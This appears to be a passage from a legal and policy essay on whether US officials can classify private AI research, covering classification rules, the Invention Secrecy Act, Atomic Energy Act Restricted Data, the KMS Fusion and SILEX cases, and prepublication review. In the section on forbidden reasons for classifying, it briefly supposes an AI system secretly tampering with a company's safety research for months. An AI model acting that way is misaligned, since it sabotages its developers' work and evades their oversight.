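Most official guidance also favours the company. The Department of Defense's *DoDM 5200.01-V1* (2012) bars officials from classifying independent research by contractors and individuals who had no access to related classified information, unless the government first acquires a proprietary interest or the company asks for classification. If the company refuses to go through the clearance process and the government acquires no interest, the information must stay unclassified. The department reorganised its classification manuals in January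 2025 but kept this passage.

The Center for Development of Security Excellence's *Original Classification Authority Desktop Reference* (2012), a Pentagon training guide, gives officials a six-step process that begins with ownership. If the government has no proprietary interest, the process ends there. The guide says the answer is "not always clear" and advises officials to consult their lawyers in difficult cases.

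The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 1203.405 Proprietary information* (2011) lets NASA examine proprietary information that a company has already given it to see whether it should be classified. For a proposal NASA declines to fund, the rule describes what would be appropriate "if it were under Government jurisdiction", which implies that receiving the proposal didn't put it there. According to a 2025 copy of the rule on CustomsMobile, NASA should ask the company to protect the proposal while another interested agency gives an opinion. If NASA can't find such an agency, it tells the company that the proposal is outside NASA's jurisdiction and should go to the director of the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO).

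The rule for cleared contractors is stricter still. Under *§ 117.13 Classification* of the Code of Federal Regulations, information that a contractor develops outside a classified contract can be classified only if it incorporates classified information the contractor had already received, and only if the government wholly or partly owns it, controls it or commissioned it. Read literally, this would stop officials from classifying a purely private method even if the company asked them to, although the Pentagon manual allows classification in that case.

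This is a good case that submitting research to the government isn't enough to make it classifiable, but it doesn't settle the law. The rules were written with defence contractors in mind, and agencies can revise them. The best-known court cases on secrecy involve former officials who had signed secrecy agreements and newspapers that had obtained government documents, so nobody disputed where the information came from. Scholars have written much more about leaks and nuclear secrets than about private research that a company volunteers. Judges usually defer to officials on whether a disclosure would cause damage, but they might defer less on whether the government owns or controls something, since courts routinely decide such questions.

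### The original, the copy, the analysis and the compilation

The answer depends on which document an official wants to classify.

| Document | Can an official classify it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The company's original | Probably not | The government neither owns nor controls it |
| The copy sent to an agency | Unsettled; probably not for the method itself | Possession may not amount to control |
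| The agency's own analysis | Yes, if it meets the other conditions | The government produced it |
| A compilation of several companies' submissions | Yes, if the combination reveals something new and damaging | The government produced the compilation |

Classification covers every copy of the same information, so if an official could lawfully classify the method in the government's copy, the method would seem to be classified on the company's servers too.

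An agency might still have a good reason to classify its file, because the file can reveal things that the company's original doesn't, such as which methods interest the government and who told it about them. The order counts an organisation that gives the government national security information in confidence as a "confidential source", so an official might be able to classify the fact that a company had reported a breakthrough without classifying the breakthrough.

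The government seems to have done something similar with the 28 messages about trusted partners that it withheld from Protect Democracy. Its secrecy claim covers its own messages. On the narrow reading of "control", each company would still be free to name its customers.

The government's own analysis is the easiest material to classify. If an official writes a memo comparing the training method with intelligence about a foreign laboratory, the government produced the memo and can classify it. The company might then be unable to read an assessment of its own research. But the order requires officials to mark which parts of a document are classified, so a quotation from the company's two pages could stay unclassified inside a Secret memo.

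Officials may classify a compilation of unclassified items if together they reveal a connection that no item reveals separately and that meets the normal tests for classification. Suppose that five companies each report how they divide their compute, and an agency puts the figures in one table. The table shows that the share going to AI research agents has tripled across the industry in a year and that one company is far ahead of the others. No single submission shows either fact, so the agency could have grounds to classify the table.

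Each company could still publish its own figures, and if all five did, anyone could rebuild the table. An agency that wanted to keep the combined figures secret would therefore have a reason to discourage publication, even though the compilation rule gives it no power to forbid it. The Department of Defense requires its officials to record decisions about compilations in their classification guides, and the Department of Commerce's *Security Classification Guide* (2024) has a section on compilations.

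### How private research can become eligible

A company can lose its protection from classification through an agreement with the government. Research that an agency pays for is produced for the government, which meets the ownership condition. An agency could also buy rights in an existing method. It is less clear whether a narrow licence to use a method for testing counts as a proprietary interest. A company that signs a disclosure agreement would be wise to have it state that the government acquires no ownership or control.

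A company could also ask the government to classify its research while keeping ownership of it. It might want the criminal penalties that protect classified information, or hope to make it harder for competitors to hire staff who know the method. But its own researchers would then be subject to the clearance rules.

Classified briefings can also cause a company's own research to become classified. Suppose two cleared researchers learn in a classified briefing that a foreign laboratory's version of their method fails on small chips, and they use this to improve the company's version. The new version may incorporate classified information. If it does, no official has to decide to classify it, because contractors must themselves classify and mark anything that restates or builds on classified information. The company could then have a classified training method on an ordinary server. Mitch and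 colleagues recommend declassified summaries, which would largely avoid this problem.

### Forbidden reasons for classifying

The order forbids officials from classifying information to hide violations of the law, inefficiency or administrative error. They also can't use classification to avoid embarrassing a person, organisation or agency, to restrain competition, or to delay the release of information that needs no protection. Officials who knowingly or negligently break these rules can be suspended, lose their authority to classify or lose their jobs.

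These limits depend on the official's purpose, which is hard to prove. If an AI system tampered with a company's safety research for three months before anyone noticed, classifying the report on it would hide a weakness that intruders could exploit, but it would also spare the company and its regulator embarrassment. An official could sincerely cite the security reason. Classifying a training method also keeps it from competitors, but the limits don't forbid that if the purpose was to keep it from a foreign state.

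The order also protects "basic scientific research information not clearly related to the national security". This doesn't help AI companies much, because a method for training a commercial model more cheaply is closer to applied than basic research, and the protection ends once an official can show a clear connection to national security. A 1985 presidential directive gives broader protection to fundamental research, but defines it as research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share, in contrast to proprietary research. That definition excludes methods a company keeps secret.

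Information also can't stay classified forever. Officials are supposed to choose a date or event after which secrecy ends. For an AI method, a sensible event might be another developer publishing the same idea. If officials can't choose a date or event, the default is ten years, which they can extend to 25. Ten years would be far too long for many AI methods.

### Challenging a decision

People who hold classified information can challenge its status, and agencies may not retaliate against them. A contractor first asks the agency for a remedy, then makes a formal written challenge. If it gets no reply within 60 days, it can ask the government's security overseers for help, and after 120 days it can appeal to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel. The contractor must protect the information in the meantime.

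Formal challenges are open only to "authorized holders", meaning people with a clearance, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need to know. If an official classified the training method, its uncleared inventors couldn't bring one. They could request a declassification review, as any member of the public can, and that can also lead to an appeal to the panel.

The panel's decisions bind the whole government and only the president can overturn them, but the panel is slow. ISOO reports more than 1,200 appeals waiting for a decision, over half of which reached the panel because an agency missed a deadline. Under rules that ISOO issued in August 2026, the panel will look for rulings that could settle many cases at once and may send neglected cases back to the agencies. This may help historians more than AI companies, whose methods could be obsolete before the panel reviews their appeals.

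### Overclassification

In 1997 a commission chaired by Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan concluded unanimously that the government classified too much and kept it secret for too long. It described secrecy as a form of regulation, except that the public can't see the rules it lives under. The commission recommended setting out the classification system in statute, but Congress didn't do so.

Later officials have mostly agreed that the government classifies too much. In 2004 a senior Pentagon security official told Congress that perhaps half of all classified information was overclassified. Thomas Kean, who chaired the commission on the September 11 attacks, said three quarters of the classified material he had read was overclassified. In 2022 Avril Haines, then director of national intelligence, wrote that flaws in the classification system were undermining national security by making it harder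 to share information.

The percentages are only personal impressions, so the appeals panel's record is better evidence. In its first two decades, the panel released all or part of roughly 70% of the documents it decided on, although people presumably appeal when they already doubt that the secrecy is justified.

The government has also spent far more on classifying information than on declassifying it. The Congressional Research Service's *Security Classified and Controlled Information* reports that annual spending on classification rose from $4.5 billion in 2001 to $7.1 billion in 2004, while spending on declassification fell from $232 million to $48.3 million, a ratio of almost 150 to 1 by 2004. Congress passed the Reducing Over-Classification Act in 2010, but Haines's letter twelve years later suggests that it didn't solve the problem.

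AI research would probably suffer from the same incentives. An official who leaves a method unclassified may get the blame if a foreign laboratory uses it, while classifying it unnecessarily hurts the company. Classification guides, which list what to classify within a subject, could make this worse because staff apply them without making a fresh judgement each time. The Federation of American Scientists noted that agencies were using more than 2,000 guides when President Obama signed the order. The Pentagon has to review each guide at least every five years, but a guide to AI methods could be badly out of date after one year.

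### The Invention Secrecy Act

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 gives the government a separate power over private inventions submitted for patents, whether or not it owns them. Patent Office staff screen new applications and show sensitive ones to the Defense Department, the Energy Department and other designated agencies. If one of these agencies concludes that publication would harm national security, the Patent Office must issue a secrecy order.

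The order stops the patent from being granted and forbids the applicant to publish or disclose the invention without permission. Anyone who deliberately violates it risks up to two years in prison and a fine of up to $10,000, and the applicant can lose the right to a patent. Applicants can't avoid these restrictions by filing abroad first, because they need a government licence to seek a foreign patent on an invention made in the United States, unless six months have passed since a US filing and no secrecy order applies.

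In peacetime a secrecy order lasts up to a year, but the government can renew it each year without limit. Inventors can appeal the order to the secretary of commerce. They can also claim compensation for the damage it does or for the government's use of the invention. If they can't agree on a sum with the agency, they can sue, but they have to prove how much they lost by not being allowed to sell the invention.

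About 6,000 secrecy orders were in force in the early 2020s. Many cover inventions that the government paid for, but some, known as "John Doe" orders, cover purely private work. In 1978, for example, inventors in Seattle received one for a cheap voice scrambler they had developed themselves. The government lifted it later that year after press coverage and protests.

A patent application can be under a secrecy order without being classified. Under the Department of Defense's manual, officials classify an application only if its contents warrant it. They can treat other applications under secrecy orders as controlled unclassified information, so an engineer without a clearance might still be able to work on the invention.

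If a company keeps a method as a trade secret and never files for a patent, the Patent Office has nothing to review and the Act doesn't apply. Sending the method to CAISI or the NSA doesn't change this, since a research disclosure isn't a patent application. Trade secrecy suits many AI methods anyway, because patent applications normally become public after 18 months and a company would struggle to prove that a rival was using its patented method inside a private data centre. But a trade secret gives no protection against a competitor who has the same idea independently.

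Some AI companies do file patents, as Google did for the transformer, so the Act could still apply to an important method. It would probably not apply to the one in the hypothetical disclosure, because the company's covering statement credits the idea to its research agents, and a federal appeals court ruled in 2022 that only a human being can be an inventor under US patent law.

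## Restricted Data, and proposals to treat AI research the same way

The Atomic Energy Act makes facts about nuclear weapons and the material inside them secret from the start, whoever discovers or owns them. This presumably applies to facts discovered by AI research agents too, since the Act has no equivalent of patent law's requirement for a human inventor. Some people who fear the effects of AI research have looked to the Act as a model for a new law.

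### "All data"

Congress passed the first version of the Atomic Energy Act in 1946 and rewrote it in 1954. The Act defines Restricted Data as "all data" on three subjects: the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons; the production of special nuclear material, which mostly means plutonium and enriched uranium; and the use of that material to produce energy. The only exception is data that officials have declassified or removed from the category under section 142. Only Congress can enlarge the category. Senator Brien McMahon, who sponsored the 1946 bill, presented this as a safeguard against officials extending the scope of a crime.

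| | National security information | Restricted Data |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Executive order | Act of Congress |
| Government ownership or control | Required, unless the government produced or commissioned the information | Not required |
| Starting point | Unclassified until an official classifies it | Classified if it fits the definition |
| End of secrecy | A set date or event | No automatic end |
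| Final appeal | An interagency panel | The Energy Department |

The Energy Department's regulation is milder than the statute. *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (10 CFR Part 1045, 2018) allows the department to classify new information only if its release could reasonably be expected to cause "undue risk to the common defense and security". The department's director of classification must consider how widely known the information is, whether it would help an adversary or a terrorist, and whether publication would benefit the economy or public debate. If significant doubt remains, the information stays unclassified. The regulation presumes that detailed weapon designs are classified and that basic science, including mathematics, is not.

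Until the director decides, however, new information that fits the definition is presumed to be classified. If no existing guide covers a document, the director has 90 days to rule on it, and its holder must protect it as Secret in the meantime. That may be tolerable for a uranium plant. But if an AI company worked under the same rule and its research agents ran 300 experiments a month, each producing something new, it would be protecting about 900 sets of results as Secret by the time the first ruling was due.

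Only the secretary of energy or the deputy secretary can classify a private company's information as Restricted Data. They must do so in writing and cannot delegate the decision. The department must then publish a notice, which can omit all the details and must protect the company's interests as well as national security.

This procedure is hard to reconcile with the idea that information can be born secret, because a secretary can't sign a decision about a discovery that nobody has reported. On the strictest reading of the Act, a physicist who works out a bomb design alone at home possesses Restricted Data immediately, while on a natural reading of the regulation, somebody has to decide first. The drafters of 1946 don't seem to have had the strict reading in mind, and no higher court has ruled on it.

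The Act partly addresses unreported discoveries by requiring inventors to report them. Under section 151, anyone who makes an invention useful in producing or using special nuclear material or atomic energy must describe it to the government within 180 days, unless they describe it in a patent application. An AI secrecy law would probably need a similar disclosure requirement, because officials would otherwise often not know what they were supposed to protect.

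### Getting information out, and the penalties for leaking it

Section 142 allows the Energy Department to declassify data that can be published without undue risk. The department shares the decision with the Defense Department when the data is mainly about the military use of nuclear weapons. The two departments can also move such data into a category called Formerly Restricted Data, which is still classified despite its name. The Energy Department reviews its classification guides at least every five years, and anyone may propose that it declassify something.

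A leak doesn't automatically declassify Restricted Data. People with access to Restricted Data may not confirm or comment on classified information that appears in public, even to say that it is wrong. Anyone who wants to publish material that might contain Restricted Data is supposed to submit it to the Department of Energy first. Formally, this includes people who have never worked for the government.

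The heaviest penalties depend on the leaker's state of mind. Someone who passes on Restricted Data intending to injure the United States or help a foreign nation can go to prison for life. If they only had reason to believe the data would be used that way, the maximum is ten years. Until 1969 the Act allowed the death penalty. The attorney general can also ask a court to stop a violation before it happens, as the government did in 1979 when The Progressive magazine planned to print an article on the hydrogen bomb.

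In May 2026 the Department of Energy's *Zero-Based Regulating* set conditional expiry dates for many regulations, including Part 1045. The department could extend each date by up to five years, according to E&E News' *DOE moves to sunset ‘outdated’ regulations*. The department also published a parallel proposal in case significant objections forced it to withdraw the rule. If Part 1045 lapsed, the Act would still cover "all data", but companies would lose the requirement for the secretary's signature, the public notice and the benefit of the doubt.

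### KMS Fusion

In 1968 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which then ran the nuclear programme, asked the physicist Keith Brueckner to attend a Soviet-organised fusion conference. Brueckner, a professor in California who had worked at the Los Alamos bomb laboratory, returned excited about using lasers to compress and heat a pellet of hydrogen fuel until it fused. The historian Alex Wellerstein told Scienceline (2015) that the AEC wasn't interested, so Brueckner did theoretical studies with Pentagon money and then approached Keeve "Kip" Siegel, an entrepreneur.

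Siegel's company, KMS, wanted to patent the idea and develop it privately. But laser fusion shares some physics with the hydrogen bomb, in which an intense burst of radiation compresses the fuel. The Atomic Energy Commission's *Lasers and Their Applications* (July 1970) classified as Secret any laser that could deliver more than a certain energy within ten nanoseconds, and studies showing that a new design could do so. LastTechAge's *KMS Fusion* (2015), a post on a personal blog, gives Brueckner's time at Los Alamos as the justification for classifying his approach.

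KMS nevertheless made substantial progress. In an interview with Wellerstein held by the American Institute of Physics (AIP), Brueckner said he went to the AEC's director of classification and got approval to continue. KMS Fusion was formed in 1971. According to GAO, it compressed fuel pellets with a laser in July 1973 and produced the first neutrons from laser fusion in the United States on 1 May 1974.

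Staff who handled Restricted Data needed an AEC clearance, which would have excluded most foreign physicists. The company still attracted eminent Americans, including Robert Hofstadter, a Nobel laureate who succeeded Brueckner as its chief scientist.

The restrictions on publishing were more awkward. According to LastTechAge, Brueckner could publish details only after John Nuckolls, of the government's Livermore laboratory, published his own version of laser fusion in 1972. The online magazine Inverse reports that Brueckner's patent filings had led the government to declassify Nuckolls's earliest work. By 1974 KMS could speak fairly freely. It announced its neutron results in a press release, and its scientists discussed later experiments with Physics Today, which published *KMS claims thermonuclear neutrons from laser implosion* (1974).

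The AEC had a conflict of interest, because it decided what KMS could publish while its own laboratories were competing with KMS. Like the executive order, the regulation now forbids officials to classify information to restrain competition. If Congress put the Energy Department in charge of AI secrets, a similar conflict could arise, because the department's laboratories do their own AI research and partner with some AI companies.

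KMS never sold any fusion power. It took government contracts in 1976 and 1977, and GAO's *The Participation of KMS Fusion, Inc* (1978) found that it had met the contracts' terms and made unique contributions to making fuel targets. Secrecy probably wasn't the main reason for its commercial failure, since nobody else has built a working laser-fusion power station either.

### SILEX

In June 2001 the Energy Department announced in the Federal Register (2001) that its secretary had classified "certain elements" of a uranium enrichment process called SILEX. An Australian company, Silex Systems, had been developing the process since 1992, and in 1996 the American company USEC had bought rights to evaluate and develop it. The notice is a few sentences long and doesn't identify the classified elements.

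If SILEX was born secret, the company had kept American nuclear secrets in an Australian laboratory for nine years without any formal decision. In practice, SILEX's status became clear only when the secretary acted. An earlier version of the private-data rule already required a personal decision and a public notice.

Secrecy News' *DOE Classifies Privately Held Info* (2001) described the decision as the first of its kind in more than 20 years and a "highly unusual infringement on freedom of speech". The newsletter later called SILEX the only case ever, but corrected this after the department's classification director remembered at least one more, involving another laser enrichment technology. Such decisions are rare, though nobody seems to have an exact count.

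The company didn't have to stop work. It licensed the process to General Electric, according to Laser Focus World's *Laser Isotope Separation*. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission later approved a commercial plant in North Carolina, despite objections from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) and other arms control advocates, who argued that the technology could help nuclear weapons spread. In 2016 Global Laser Enrichment, the company commercialising SILEX, agreed to buy more than 200,000 tonnes of depleted uranium from the Energy Department.

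The inventors were Australians, and the ordinary clearance rules would have barred them from Restricted Data. The Act permits exchanges of such data with another country under a formal agreement, and Silex says the United States and Australia signed one in May 2000. Both governments then classified the technology, so the Australian staff could keep working under their own country's rules. A company with researchers from 30 countries would need many such agreements, and the United States would be unlikely to sign one with China.

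Silex could still describe the process in general terms. It uses a laser to excite molecules containing uranium-235, the isotope that reactors and bombs need. Few technical details became public, although FAS's *A Glimpse of the SILEX Uranium Enrichment Process* identified some new ones in a paper from Los Alamos, a government laboratory.

The US government had classified SILEX to protect national security, but Global Laser Enrichment confirmed to ExchangeMonitor (2014) that none of the uranium it produced could be used for national security purposes. A rival attributed this to restrictions that limit foreign technology, such as SILEX, to peaceful uses.

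Silex still calls its planned Kentucky plant a "potential" facility. The weak uranium market after the 2011 Fukushima accident probably delayed the project more than secrecy did. Enrichment companies already need government licences and guarded sites, so classification adds less of a burden for them than it would for a software company.

### Could an AI model already be Restricted Data?

The Act might already apply to some AI models. Zhang and Henderson, in *AI "Born Secret"?*, argue that a model which explains how to build a nuclear bomb may be communicating Restricted Data, even if it pieced the explanation together from public sources. They cite John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who designed a bomb on paper in 1976 using only public information. They say the government classified his work.

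How Restricted Data rules would apply to a model may depend on whether a company runs it on its own servers or lets anyone download its weights. If a company can filter the answers, perhaps only the dangerous answers are Restricted Data. An open model is harder to deal with because users can remove its safeguards and nobody can recall its weights after release. The weights themselves might be born secret if people could retrieve a weapon design from them.

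Zhang and Henderson think that the requirement about the leaker's state of mind may give developers little protection. Once the government had shown that the article could cause harm, the judge in the Progressive case largely assumed that the publisher had reason to believe it would. A prosecutor might similarly use an AI company's own warnings about nuclear misuse to show that the company had reason to expect harm. This would unfortunately give companies a reason not to test their models carefully and report the results, since doing so would create evidence against them.

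No court has applied the Act to an AI model, and there are reasons to doubt that it would reach as far as they suggest. A model might produce a bomb design that wouldn't work, and it is unclear whether such a design counts as data about weapons. The Energy Department might also prefer quiet cooperation to litigation, as it did in its work with Anthropic on nuclear safeguards. If the secretary did classify a model as private information, the regulation would require a public notice, so outsiders would at least learn of the decision.

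The argument covers the information in a model but not how a company trained it, so in the hypothetical disclosure neither the training method nor the compute split would be Restricted Data. The run logs could contain Restricted Data if an experiment had tested the model on weapon design. The company would then need to remove those entries or find reviewers with the right Energy Department clearance.

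Zhang and Henderson themselves doubt that restricting information is the right approach in the long run. They suggest that if ordinary people can use models that reconstruct nuclear secrets, governments should perhaps focus their controls on the later stages of building a weapon.

### A classification law for AI research

In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) consider how Congress could protect AI research itself. Under their scheme, Congress would authorize certain agencies to classify sensitive AI research, including work done outside government, and researchers could publish it only after the government declassified it. Mark and Scher describe classification as a sound policy but don't specifically endorse prioritizing it, and they leave open exactly which research the law would cover.

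Mark and Scher think Congress has to act because no agency has this authority now. Under the "major questions" doctrine, courts expect clear authorisation from Congress before an agency makes decisions of great economic or political importance. The Supreme Court used the doctrine in 2022 to block an environmental rule that would have reshaped the electricity industry. Private investment in AI passed $100 billion in 2024, so Mark and Scher expect courts to apply the doctrine to AI as well. In 2024, the Court also ended the courts' practice of deferring to agencies' interpretations of unclear laws.

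A president might try to make AI research secret under the Defense Production Act, which the Biden administration invoked in a 2023 executive order on AI. Mark and Scher consider this approach risky. The law exists to secure supplies for national defence, and making research secret does not increase supply.

There is also a simpler reason to use a statute, which is that an executive order can't create a new crime. Even if a president removed the ownership condition from the executive order on classification, the government would have to try to apply older espionage laws to uncleared researchers who published their own work. A statute could state who had to keep the secret and the penalty for disclosing it.

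Mark and Scher also worry that an agency would be too slow even with a new statute. A major regulation can spend 90 days in White House review, 30 to 60 days open for public comment, and up to 90 more days in a final review. Collecting information from ten or more companies requires a separate approval, which they say can take 208 days, although the steps they list add up to 268. They want Congress to exempt AI rules from much of this process. That would help the agency keep up with the technology, but it would also give the public fewer chances to object to rules about what researchers may say.

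They expect secrecy to be harder to enforce for AI research than it was for nuclear weapons. A physicist who knows how a bomb works still needs materials that are almost impossible to buy, while an AI researcher can share a method online and others can start experimenting with it on personal computers. Prosecuting someone for a leak can also expose more secrets in court, so officials often deal with leaks privately. Prosecutions over Restricted Data are especially rare. Even when Ben-Ami Kadish, a former Army engineer, was arrested in 2008 for giving Israel documents that included Restricted Data, prosecutors charged him under the espionage laws.

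Mark and Scher conclude from this that monitoring would be extremely difficult, if not impossible, without a robust classification scheme. But the same facts could support the opposite conclusion, because classifying a secret that is easy to copy, easy to use and hard to trace may burden people who obey the law without stopping those who don't. A scheme would probably work best against publication by large companies, which have lawyers and a lot to lose, and worst against theft, which is already illegal.

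### How well the nuclear comparison fits

The definition of Restricted Data works fairly well because it is tied to physical things. Most scientists can tell whether they are working on a bomb or an enrichment plant. Borderline cases such as KMS's lasers have been difficult, but the AEC could at least define the boundary in terms of energy and time.

AI research has no obvious counterpart to plutonium. A method that trains a chatbot more efficiently may also train a model that predicts protein structures. Congress could define the subject by its effect, for example by covering any method that halves the cost of training a frontier model. But researchers often can't know a method's effect until they have tested it at scale, so they couldn't tell whether an idea was classified when they first had it.

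Congress could instead cover the methods used in training runs above a set amount of compute, but the threshold would soon be out of date. If algorithms kept improving at the historical rate, a limit of 10^26 operations would have to fall to about 1.25 × 10^25 within two years to cover the same capability, and each reduction would bring in more companies and universities. An agency that classified methods one by one would avoid some of these problems, but it would have to learn about each method first.

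AI also differs from nuclear weapons in who holds the knowledge and how much of it is public. When Congress passed the 1946 Act, the basic physics was public, but the US government had developed the first atomic bombs itself and held most of the practical knowledge. With AI, private companies hold the newest methods. The basic design of language models has been public since 2017 and anyone can download capable models, so a classification law couldn't make either secret again.

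Secrecy might still protect a new finding. Mark and Scher recount how physicists, led by Leo Szilard, began withholding papers before the US government required it. One unpublished result showed that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists made a similar measurement, got it wrong and turned to heavy water, which they could never obtain in sufficient quantities. Keeping the graphite result secret seems to have helped, even though a single measurement is shorter than the hypothetical disclosure's two-page method. But this required the cooperation of only a small group of scientists who already feared the same enemy.

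Under a law copied closely from the nuclear rules, a classified method would remain classified until officials released it, even if a foreign laboratory had published it. Cleared engineers at American companies might then be unable to discuss a paper that their Chinese competitors were using.

The scarcity of fissile material has always supported nuclear secrecy. A stolen bomb design is of little use without plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and producing either takes a large industrial plant. Mark and Scher compare advanced chips to these materials. The comparison is reasonable for the largest training runs, which need enormous data centres, but weaker for research, because many new methods take only a few chips to develop.

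Better AI methods can also make up for a shortage of chips. A good bomb design can save some plutonium, but no design can make a bomb work with unenriched uranium. Chip controls therefore protect less against a leaked AI method than plutonium controls do against a leaked bomb design.

The government could eventually separate much of civilian nuclear knowledge from military knowledge. The 1954 Act opened nuclear research to industry, and the regulation now presumes that information about civilian power reactors is unclassified, with an exception for enrichment technology. AI companies use largely the same methods for customer service, medicine and cyber operations, so there is no similar body of civilian knowledge to release.

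Civilian use could continue under classification. People can use an AI model without knowing how its developer trained it, just as electricity customers don't need to know how a nuclear plant's uranium was enriched. Classification would mainly hurt other researchers, who couldn't build on the method or check it, and the company's own uncleared staff. Frontier companies already keep many methods from outsiders, so classification might reduce openness less than it first appears. But a company can publish a trade secret whenever it likes, and it would lose that freedom under a law like the Atomic Energy Act.

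### Marc Andreessen's account

In a December 2024 interview with the journalist Bari Weiss, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen described meetings with Biden administration officials earlier that year. He said he had objected that the government couldn't lock down AI because the mathematics was public and universities taught it everywhere. By his account, the officials replied that the government had classified whole areas of physics during the Cold War and could do the same to the mathematics behind AI if it decided it had to.

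Andreessen didn't name the officials, so his story is hard to check. He was also a prominent critic of the administration and had backed Donald Trump in the election. The officials may have made a serious threat, or they may have made a loose historical comparison that Andreessen, an investor in AI startups, heard as a threat.

The historical claim is partly true. The government kept its laser fusion work secret for about a decade, and KMS needed approval to pursue its own. But most of physics remained open, and officials had a statute covering nuclear weapons and materials. They have no such statute for AI, and even under the nuclear regulation, mathematics is presumed unclassified.

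## How classification can stop a company publishing its own work

A company might not be free to publish a training method because officials have classified it, because staff who have read government secrets must submit their writing for review, or because the company can't tell whether a paper overlaps with a secret. Officials mostly lack the power to classify private research, but review duties and uncertainty can affect a company even if nobody has classified its work.

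### When the method itself becomes classified

If an agency helped pay for the two-page method in the hypothetical disclosure and then lawfully classified it, the company would have to mark its copies, move them to approved storage and end access to the method for staff without clearances. The company could not describe the method in a paper, talk or code release until officials declassified it. The rules for cleared contractors would also require the company to get approval before releasing unclassified information about the classified contract.

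A classification marking doesn't stop publication by itself. Mark and Scher point out that when newspapers obtained the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War, they were free to publish until the government went to court. An uncleared inventor who had signed nothing would be in a similar position, with the added risk of prosecution afterwards. A cleared company would have much more to lose, including its clearance and its government contracts, so it would rarely publish in defiance of a marking.

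### What cleared staff sign

Anyone who receives classified information must first sign the U.S. government's *Classified Information Nondisclosure Agreement* (Standard Form 312, or SF 312). According to eCFR's *Prescribed standard forms*, this applies to contractors' employees as well as officials, and agencies must keep the signed forms for 50 years.

Signers promise never to give classified information to anyone the government hasn't authorised. The promise covers conversations and unmarked documents, and lasts for life unless an official releases the signer in writing. Signers who are unsure whether something is classified must check with an official before disclosing it. They also sign over any future royalties from an unauthorised disclosure, and accept that the government may ask a court to block such a disclosure.

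Under the form, the classified information that signers receive is government property or under government control. This shouldn't give the government any rights over a company's unclassified research. However, the form also covers information that meets the standards for classification while officials are still deciding whether to classify it. If an agency were considering whether to classify a method, a cleared researcher who knew this might have to keep quiet about the method while an uncleared colleague presented it at a conference.

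ISOO's *Classified Information Nondisclosure Agreement (Standard Form 312) Briefing Booklet*, which predates the current executive order, says SF 312 contains no duty, "explicit or implicit", to submit manuscripts for review, and recommends voluntary review for anyone with doubts. But people who read the intelligence that SCIFs protect sign another agreement, Form 4414, which requires them to submit any text that contains this intelligence or that they have reason to believe derives from it. The government promises an answer within 30 working days.

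The two cleared researchers who discussed a foreign laboratory's method in a SCIF would therefore probably have to submit later papers on that subject for government review before publication. Their uncleared colleagues wouldn't have to, unless they wrote a paper with one of those two.

### Snepp and later cases on prepublication review

Frank Snepp joined the CIA in 1968 and signed an agreement to publish nothing about the agency without its approval. In 1977 he published a book about the fall of Saigon without submitting it. The government didn't claim in court that the book contained any classified information. The U.S. Supreme Court nevertheless held in *Snepp v. United States* (1980) that he had breached a duty of trust, and it awarded the government all his proceeds from the book.

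The Court reasoned that a former agent may not realise which harmless-looking details would help a foreign service, so the CIA needs to check for itself. Three justices dissented. The majority decided the case without hearing oral argument and said little about the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. Critics have objected to both ever since, but the decision still stands.

In Edgar v. Haines, the leading recent case, five former intelligence and military employees argued that the government's review systems had vague standards, gave reviewers too much discretion and set no firm deadlines. A federal appeals court rejected the challenge in 2021, relying heavily on Snepp, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2022.

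The government has had less success in stopping books at the last minute. In 2020 a judge refused to block the memoir of John Bolton, a former national security adviser, although he thought Bolton had probably broken his agreements. Copies had already gone to bookshops across the country. The government could still pursue Bolton's earnings, but it dropped its lawsuit a year later. Losing royalties would mean little to an AI researcher who publishes papers for free. The threat to the company's classified work would matter more. According to ISOO's booklet, the government can revoke an employee's clearance and may also seek to end the employer's contract or claim damages.

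### Holding back for fear of an overlap

Suppose a company prepares 50 papers a year and one of them contains something an agency has classified. If staff can't tell which one, they may send many papers for review or quietly drop the whole subject. The public could then miss out on far more than one paper, because others would be delayed or abandoned.

If a company asks officials whether it can publish a specific result, they may prefer to say nothing, because warning against publication would reveal that the result matters to the government. A cleared employee also can't safely rely on finding the same idea in a newspaper, because publication doesn't declassify it.

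The former 32 CFR 2003.20 made people liable under SF 312 only if they knew or reasonably should have known that the information was classified or being considered for classification. "Pure speculation" was not enough. The current regulation omits this passage. A court might well apply a similar standard anyway, but a cautious company lawyer would probably recommend waiting to publish.

### Proving independent discovery

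People sometimes discover government secrets on their own. By 1974, researchers at Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, had worked out the essentials of public-key cryptography, which lets people communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. American academics with no access to GCHQ's work published the same ideas in 1976 and 1977. The British government kept GCHQ's discovery secret until 1997.

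An AI company whose researchers had attended a classified briefing would find its independence harder to prove than those academics did. In court, the government would normally have to prove that the company had disclosed a secret. But officials can suspend a clearance without winning a lawsuit, so in practice the company would want convincing evidence ready. It could collect several kinds:

| Evidence | What it could show | Main weakness |
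|---|---|---|
| Digital fingerprints of research files, dated by an outside body | The method existed before the briefing | Says nothing about later improvements |
| Complete logs, including failed experiments | How the team reached the result | Someone could have chosen the experiments after a hint |
| A record of who attended each briefing and its general subject | Which projects the briefing might have influenced | The record may itself be classified |
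| Separate briefed and unbriefed teams | The inventors had no contact with the secret | Managers may work with both teams |

A digital fingerprint, or hash, is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file. Changing even one letter of the file changes the string. The company can lodge the fingerprint with an outside body without revealing the method. In the hypothetical disclosure, the company could lodge fingerprints of the method and all 300 run logs before its researchers entered the SCIF.

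Later work needs stronger separation than the "clean room" that software companies have used to guard against copyright claims. In the 1980s, Phoenix Technologies had one group study the basic software of IBM's personal computer and describe what it did, while engineers who had never seen IBM's code wrote a replacement. If the information were classified, the first group couldn't give the engineers even that description.

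The most awkward influence of classified information may not be visible in the finished code. A manager who has been briefed that a foreign laboratory's approach failed might cancel similar experiments without explaining why, saving the unbriefed team months. To prevent this, the company would have to stop briefed staff from choosing experiments or allocating compute on the subject. That would be a serious loss, since officials often most want to brief the people who lead the research.

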